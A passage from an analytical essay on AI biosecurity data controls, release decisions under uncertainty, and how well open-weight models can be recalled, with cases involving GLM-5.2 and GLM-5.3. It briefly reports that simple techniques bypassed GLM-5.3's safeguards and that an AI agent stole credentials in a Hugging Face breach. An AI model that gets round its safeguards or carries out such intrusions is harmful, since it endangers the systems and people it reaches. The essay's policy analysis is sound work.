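Neither team had a version of Evo 2 trained with the missing viruses, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had returned. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training protein models in pairs, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much for other proteins.

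Further training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computation cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but the team trained only one model of each kind and could not test that. Their estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, which they consider reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

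### Why new data matters more than old data

The effects of filtering seem to last when the missing material is hard to find, as suitable text on biological threats may be, and to be easy to undo when anyone can download it. Leaving data out of a training set doesn't remove it from the web. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that when developers leave out virology data, other people can take their models and add it back.

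Withdrawing the public viral genome sequences now would not affect the copies that laboratories and companies already hold. But an unpublished set of measurements may have so few holders that its owner can still keep it from spreading.

A good deal of future data may be worth controlling. A chapter of the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will keep relying on large datasets, and a summary of that chapter, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), notes that well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

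### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for controlling such data. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it. The controls would apply to newly created data and leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted.

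| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect | Users must prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure research environment |
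| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and receive only results that someone has checked. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way. Like hosting a model, this lets people use the data without getting a copy. A model trained on the data could still retain some of it, so Bloomfield and colleagues would ban exporting weights trained on the most hazardous material.

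They want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a related article in *Science*, mentions that more than 100 researchers backed a call to prevent harmful uses of such AI systems. The researchers endorsed data controls in principle, but may not all support these five levels.

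Others have proposed controls on models and tools as well. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January framework from NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats. The framework would set access to each biological AI tool according to the tool's risk. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions language models refuse, recommends removing one class of content from pretraining data and opening another to verified scientists. It notes that neighbouring fields have systems for verifying users, but that nobody has systematically deployed them for AI biosecurity.

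The experiments support only part of the BDL proposal. They removed sequence data, most of which falls under BDL-1. The higher levels mainly cover measurements of what viruses do, and none of the experiments tested the effect of withholding them from a model. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements are especially important, but acknowledge that some models already predict viral traits from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, the levels would need revision.

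It is also an open question, according to NTI, whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or much more. Maiwald and colleagues found that excluding data on some viral families barely changed performance on others, which suggests that narrow controls could work. But Wei and colleagues found that a model can learn about one species from its close relatives, so restricting data on a single species would probably achieve little.

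### Lost research, imperfect filters and determined actors

Restrictions could slow research that protects people. Black and colleagues acknowledge that a model with little knowledge of viruses may be less useful for designing vaccines, particularly in an epidemic, when speed matters most. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that legitimate researchers would keep regulated access. There is some reason to doubt this, since US government committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and their decisions are hard to appeal. The proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeals body.

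It would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That seems sensible, but the release would effectively be permanent, and officials would have to weigh that during an emergency.

Another objection is that filters remove too much. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about one in twelve pretraining documents, many of them probably harmless. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large, well-trained models benefit even from text that developers usually discard as poor. That study examined filtering for quality rather than danger, but it suggests that removing too much text harms models in ways that standard tests may miss. Rathi and Radford partly answer the objection with their finding that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, with less damage to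 knowledge of biology.

Filters also miss harmful passages, and Bengio and colleagues warn that developers can hardly be sure of finding them all in datasets as large as those used to train leading models. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could work well if they set it to remove more text and trained the model for long enough. Occasional misses are then less serious, but the filter also removes more harmless text.

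The hardest objection to answer is that determined actors can gather the data themselves, as they can with published viral sequences. But Bloomfield and colleagues argue that producing new laboratory measurements takes money and expertise, whereas computing and coding help are becoming easier to get. Those requirements should stop many individuals but not a government with its own laboratories. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that outsiders can't easily judge what a model could learn from private or state-controlled datasets.

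Controls in one country would also do little if laboratories elsewhere published similar measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

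## Deciding on release when recall is only partial

A developer who has filtered a model's training data must still decide whether to publish the model, often before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Economists have studied similar decisions since the 1970s. For example, a government that is unsure whether to flood a valley for a dam can build the dam later, but if it builds now, it can't get the valley back.

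### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits can make an irreversible act look better than it is, because it leaves out the value of keeping the chance to use what one learns later. They called this "quasi-option value". In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, Claude Henry similarly showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results hold even for people who are not averse to risk.

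Waiting has this value only if new information arrives and could change the decision. A developer who would publish a model regardless of its safety test results gains nothing by waiting for them.

If a developer could end all use of an artifact after releasing it, it would have little reason to wait, because it could publish now, learn from experience and undo the release if necessary. If it couldn't end any of that use, publishing would be irreversible and the developer would have more reason to wait. Most releases of data and weights fall between these extremes, and the best choice depends on how much harm a recall would stop.

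### A two-period example

Suppose releasing an artifact brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the artifact contains a hazard, which would cause harm of 150 in the second period. At the end of the first period, the developer learns whether the hazard is real, whether or not it has released the artifact.

A developer that waits gets nothing in the first period. In the second, it releases the artifact only if there is no hazard, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

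A developer who releases now gets 10 in the first period. There is a 90% chance of another 10 in the second, which adds 9. In the remaining 10% of cases, the developer discovers the hazard and withdraws the artifact, which stops a share u of the use and a share h of the harm. The use that continues still brings some benefit. Releasing now is therefore worth

10 + 9 + 0.1 × [10(1 − u) − 150(1 − h)] = 19 + (1 − u) − 15(1 − h).

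| What recall achieves | Use stopped (u) | Harm stopped (h) | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 19 | 9 | Release |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 5 | 9 | Wait |
| Mostly casual users stop | 72.5% | 8.75% | 5.6 | 9 | Wait |
| Harm wrongly assumed to fall as much as use | 72.5% | 72.5% | 15.2 | 9 | Release |

The third row uses the invented figures from the earlier example of casual and determined users. Waiting is clearly better there, but a developer who expected use to fall by 72.5%, and assumed that harm would fall by the same percentage, would choose to release. That mistake would make the outcome 3.4 worse on average, the difference between 9 and 5.6.

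Even with no recall, releasing now is worth 5, so a developer choosing only between releasing now and never releasing would release. Waiting is better than both because it lets the developer avoid the hazard while keeping most of the second period's benefit. Waiting is valuable only because of the information it provides. Without that information, a release in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5 on average, and the developer would not go ahead.

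Partial recall is still worth attempting after the hazard is discovered. In the third row, withdrawing the artifact gives up 7.25 of benefit to avoid about 13.1 of harm. But at the time of the release decision, the possibility of recall adds only about 0.6 to the expected value of releasing, because the hazard has a 10% chance of being real. If use fell by the same amount, recall would have to prevent about 31.5% of the harm for releasing now to be as good as waiting.

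### What happens if waiting reveals less

The example assumes that nothing matters after the second period, that no harm occurs in the first, and that the developer withdraws a hazardous artifact at once. It also leaves out rivals. Adding more periods would usually strengthen the case for waiting, because a delay gives up one period's benefit, while surviving copies could cause harm in every later period.

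The assumption that waiting always reveals the hazard is especially generous. Suppose instead that the developer has only a 50% chance of discovering a real hazard by the end of the first period, whether or not it has released the artifact, and that an undiscovered hazard does its full harm. A developer who waits would then have a 5% chance of releasing something hazardous in the second period, at a net loss of 140. Waiting is worth 9 − 7 = 2, while releasing now is worth about 5.3. Releasing now is better unless the developer has at least a roughly 75% chance of discovering the hazard.

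If the chance of a hazard were 20% instead of 10%, never releasing the artifact would be the best choice with the same unreliable test, so a poor test isn't generally a reason to release. Delay is most useful when a developer has a serious but uncertain concern and a good way to investigate it.

### Irreversible, but compared with what?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of model weights as irreversible. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend a policy.

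Arrow and Fisher's argument helps somewhat with this dilemma, because it is a reason for caution about whichever act is harder to undo. A government can repeal a rule that delays publication, though perhaps slowly, but nobody can unpublish weights. Delay can also do irreversible harm, however. If a model would help develop a medicine, releasing the model later won't help people who die in the meantime.

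Other researchers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued for this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the consultancy Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, also use it, and consider the added risk minimal if an open model provides only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

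This test can reverse the result of the two-period example. If slightly more than a quarter of the 150 in harm would have happened anyway through other models, releasing now would be better than waiting. But those models would presumably supply some of the benefit too, and if they supplied the same share of both, waiting would still be better. In this example, considering marginal risk favours release only if substitutes replace considerably more of the harm than of the benefit. That could happen when attackers already have an unrestricted model but hospitals still need one they can run without sending patient data to another company.

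Attackers can use downloaded weights more freely than a hosted model, whose provider can filter requests and close accounts. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test an open model after trying to remove its safeguards, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

Repeated comparisons can also hide growth in the total risk. If ten releases each raise the existing risk by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend periodically reviewing the cumulative trend.

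Some defenders of openness worry more about who controls AI than about any single model. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, sees preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. The article contrasts Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants more open American models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Both companies have commercial interests in the outcome. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, withholding weights would also do irreversible harm if it gave a few companies control that was hard to take back.

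### GLM-5.2 and the need for a model that nobody can switch off

In July 2026, attackers used a malicious dataset to break into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads. An AI agent system then stole credentials and moved through several groups of the company's computers over a weekend.

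Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

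The benefit here depends on having the weights. A hosted provider could have solved the first problem by relaxing its safeguards for verified defenders, but the company would still have had to send sensitive logs to an outsider. Irreversibility also helps such users. Vonk (2026) points out in *Open weights, no brakes* that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model on the user's own machine. A defender who depended on Fable 5 would have lost it without warning in June.

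One incident can't establish whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face did not know whether the attackers had used an open model or bypassed a hosted model's safeguards, and it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". As the largest host of open models, it also has an interest in their reputation. But the incident does show that it would be wrong to count every download after a withdrawal as harmful, so the two-period example gives continued use some benefit.

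GLM-5.2 was less capable than the best hosted models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was similar to a Claude model from February. A somewhat older model may therefore be enough for some defensive work, which weakens the case for publishing the newest weights immediately.

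### GLM-5.3 and the opposite concern

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, caused much more alarm. In August 2026, the company announced that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

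A month later, Anthropic published an analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It concluded that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities to Claude Mythos Preview but no meaningful safeguards. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April because it could build cyberattacks. Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

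| Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of a program, across 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

These figures come from Vonk, who adds that GLM-5.2 scored zero on the second test. Both gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could be due to chance. Vonk also puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, so stronger refusals would probably have delayed a determined attacker only briefly.

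Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI shared its view of the model's abilities. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment from 17 September that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They also accept that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, thought some warnings had gone too far. In early October, he noted that there was little public evidence of new harm more than a month after the weights came out. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had become open in April. After a wave of serious software flaws became public later that month, he wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive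 and difficult change in how companies secure their software.

Lambert's best argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in the Firefox browser. A real attacker would still have to put the page online, attract victims and profit from their files. People who predicted a disaster should also become less confident with each month that passes without one.

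Two months is a short time, however, and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. More importantly, conditions had changed between April, when Mythos Preview would have been openly released, and the release of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the limited release. If software makers fixed many of them, the lack of a disaster in the autumn may be partly due to the delay, and it does not show that an open release in the spring would have been safe.

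A delay can therefore reduce a hazard as well as reveal one. Suppose the developer in the two-period example knew the hazard was real but expected defenders to cut the harm from 150 to 5 if they had one period to prepare. It would lose by releasing now but could gain by releasing in the second period, even if it learned nothing new about its model, because the benefit of 10 would then exceed the remaining harm.

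A delay like this helps only until other developers catch up. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Withholding weights for a year might therefore gain defenders only about half a year, unless other developers waited too.

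### What each kind of release leaves recallable

Besides publishing or waiting, a developer can usually offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Suppose a hosted trial provided 40% of the benefit of an open release in the first period and revealed the hazard just as reliably. It would be worth 4 + 9 = 13, more than either waiting (9) or releasing now with weak recall (5.6). The developer would learn from real users and could still shut the model down.

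| Choice | What outsiders hold | What the developer can still stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | Outputs | All use of the model, unless someone has stolen the weights | Use of saved outputs and models trained on them |
| Hosted first, weights later | Outputs, then copies | All use until it publishes the weights | Use of copies after that |
| Gated download | Copies held by approved people | New downloads, and use by holders who comply | Use of leaked copies |
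| Open download, restrictive licence | Copies held by anyone | Its own downloads, and many public copies through copyright notices | Use of private copies and torrents |
| Open download, permissive licence | Copies held by anyone | Its own downloads | Nearly all other use |

A hosted service also lets the developer watch for misuse and use what it learns to decide how much access to allow next. Tse and colleagues point out that once people run the weights themselves, the developer must rely on indirect signs, such as misuse of similar hosted models or changes to derivatives on public sites.

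The main weakness of staged release is that it protects people only until the last stage. Z.ai kept full control of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, then gave up almost all of it by publishing them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice because Z.ai finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights. But two of the framework's three options for risky models, staged release and gated access, can still leave many people with copies. The value of Z.ai's delay depends on whether any test result would have stopped publication and on how many flaws defenders could fix in two weeks. A developer could make a staged release more credible by announcing in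 advance which results would lead it to keep the weights private.

Gating a download helps mainly by reducing the number of copies and the chance that each leaks. In the simple model of reposting, a developer who wants less than a 5% chance of a leak can approve only five people if each has a 1% chance of leaking the files. If identity checks and contracts cut that chance to 0.1%, the developer can approve 51. That might be enough for outside auditors or a few specialised laboratories, but not for everyone who wants to use a popular research model. Meta approved researchers individually for LLaMA and still lost control of the model in about a week.

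Tse and colleagues propose choosing among these options by sorting models into three zones according to their tested risk. A developer can openly release a green-zone model, whose risk remains acceptable even after someone strips its safeguards. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and suspend the release of a red-zone one. If a model moves into the red zone after publication, the only options left under the framework are "ecosystem-level responses", such as action by hosting sites, which amount to partial recall.

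How reliably a developer can assign a model to a tier depends on its tests, and it has to predict what other people will be able to do with the model after months of modifying it with tools that may not exist yet. Tse and colleagues want estimates of the remaining risk to carry wider uncertainty for open models than for hosted ones. That should mean placing borderline models in the stricter tier, because a developer can release a hosted model openly later but can't reverse an open release.

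The same reasoning applies to datasets, although fewer release options are common in practice. A creator could let researchers run code against the data in a secure environment, then publish the files if no serious problem emerged. LAION did the reverse. It published LAION-5B to everyone and restricted access only when it released the cleaned replacement. A secure environment would have been expensive for a collection that large, but selected auditors with a few months of access might have found the illegal links before thousands of people had the list.

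### What EU law can recall

Since 2 August 2026, *Article 93* of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it, or recall it. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make legally binding any safety commitments the provider offers. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There seems to be no public case of the Commission using this power to recall a model.

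The power should work well against a hosted model, because the provider can end access in the EU. For an open-weight model, it can make the provider close its own download page and perhaps ask hosting sites to remove copies. It can't make the provider delete files from computers the provider can't access.

The Commission's request also goes to the provider, not to everyone with a copy. Tse and colleagues note that a person who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become a provider under the EU rules. The Commission might therefore be able to act against the makers of well-known derivatives, but it would have to identify each maker. A person who reposts the original weights unchanged would not become a provider in this way.

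A fine also matters much less to a foreign developer without customers or assets in Europe than to a company that wants to keep doing business there. Even a foreign provider willing to comply could not recover copies from users on other continents.

*Article 93* is thus likely to be most useful before a model's weights are published. During GLM-5.3's two weeks of restricted access, a binding order not to publish the weights could in principle have prevented the release, if Z.ai had obeyed it. An order issued a day after publication could have reduced new downloads but could not have ended use. But the Commission must justify its intervention, and the best evidence of harm may appear only after the weights are public.

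### What US export controls can reach

The order that shut down Fable 5 shows how powerful export controls can be against a hosted model. But foreign users soon had an alternative, though not an equal one. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, notes that Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order. He suspects that the company wanted to take advantage of resentment towards Anthropic. American export controls did not prevent Z.ai from also publishing the weights, which it did on 16 June, according to CAISI. Anyone could then download a fairly strong Chinese model four days into a 19-day American ban.

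Controls on published weights are much weaker, even when the developer is American. The US Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule issued in January 2025, set export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted models with published weights. In May 2025, before most of the rule took effect, the department announced that it would rescind it. The exemption made practical sense because requiring a licence to send files abroad has little purpose once people there can already download them.

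The US government could still try to make American companies remove public copies. Since GitHub and Hugging Face are both American, such an order could make a popular model considerably harder to find, but copies would remain on private disks, in torrents and on foreign sites such as China's ModelScope. The State Department's demand to remove the Liberator gun files achieved less than such an order could, because it reached only the group that had published them. An order against speech or published code would also face a legal challenge, as that demand did.

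Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has argued that dangerous models can't be kept from bad actors. It recommends that governments plan for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and that they put less effort into export bans and more into securing their own systems. This is sensible long-term advice, given how quickly open models have been catching up. The timing of a release still matters, because securing government and private systems takes time, and controls on closed models may provide some of it.

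Bengio and colleagues list practical defences, such as isolating infected parts of a network, keeping offline backups and screening orders for synthetic DNA, but they found little research on how well these work against AI-related threats. A developer should therefore be cautious about publishing a model on the assumption that society will adapt in time. The harm of 150 in the two-period example could shrink while the developer waits, but it won't do so automatically.

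### Withdrawal can hide the evidence

Withdrawing an artifact can also hinder critics and auditors who need to examine it. Researchers used old copies of LAION-400M to study bias, and Thiel could find illegal links in LAION-5B only because the dataset was public. If creators delete a faulty dataset as soon as someone complains, outsiders may never learn how serious the fault was or which models it affected. A company could even withdraw an artifact to end an embarrassing investigation.

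The objection applies to models too. Tse and colleagues point out that some safety research requires direct access to the weights, because a hosted service doesn't give access to a model's internal workings. When a developer withdraws an open model and asks people to delete their copies, researchers who comply can no longer do this work, so careful researchers may have less access than those who keep their copies.

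A restricted archive would answer much of this objection. An independent library or laboratory would keep one copy of the withdrawn artifact and let approved researchers study it for stated purposes. For dangerous material, the archive could use the kind of secure research environment that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for data on pathogens. A public page could list the reason for the withdrawal and the artifact's hashes, so that hosts could recognise exact copies without obtaining the files. For illegal or highly dangerous files, the archive might share the hashes only with hosts, since people can also use hashes to search for copies.

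The risk an archive adds depends on how many copies exist elsewhere. In the simple model, if 500 people each have a 1% chance of reposting an artifact, the chance that at least one does is 99.34%. Adding an archive with the same 1% chance of a leak raises this only to 99.35%. If the developer has never released the weights, however, an archive could double the number of places a thief could steal them from. An archive is therefore easiest to justify for an artifact that is already widespread, and needs much stronger security for a hosted model.

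Some material should not be in such an archive. Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in many countries, and the people in them would still be harmed if only researchers had access. An archive of LAION-5B could keep the captions, hashes and a list of affected models while an authorised body, such as the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, dealt with the illegal entries. People pictured in a face dataset might reasonably object to any further access, even by researchers who want to expose how a company obtained their photographs.

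Someone also has to decide who may use the archive. A developer might refuse its critics, and a government might refuse foreign researchers or take months to answer, as US committees sometimes do with requests for genetic data. An independent panel with published criteria and deadlines would reduce both problems, though it would need long-term funding. The developer could arrange this before release, when it still has every copy and some reason to accept outside conditions.
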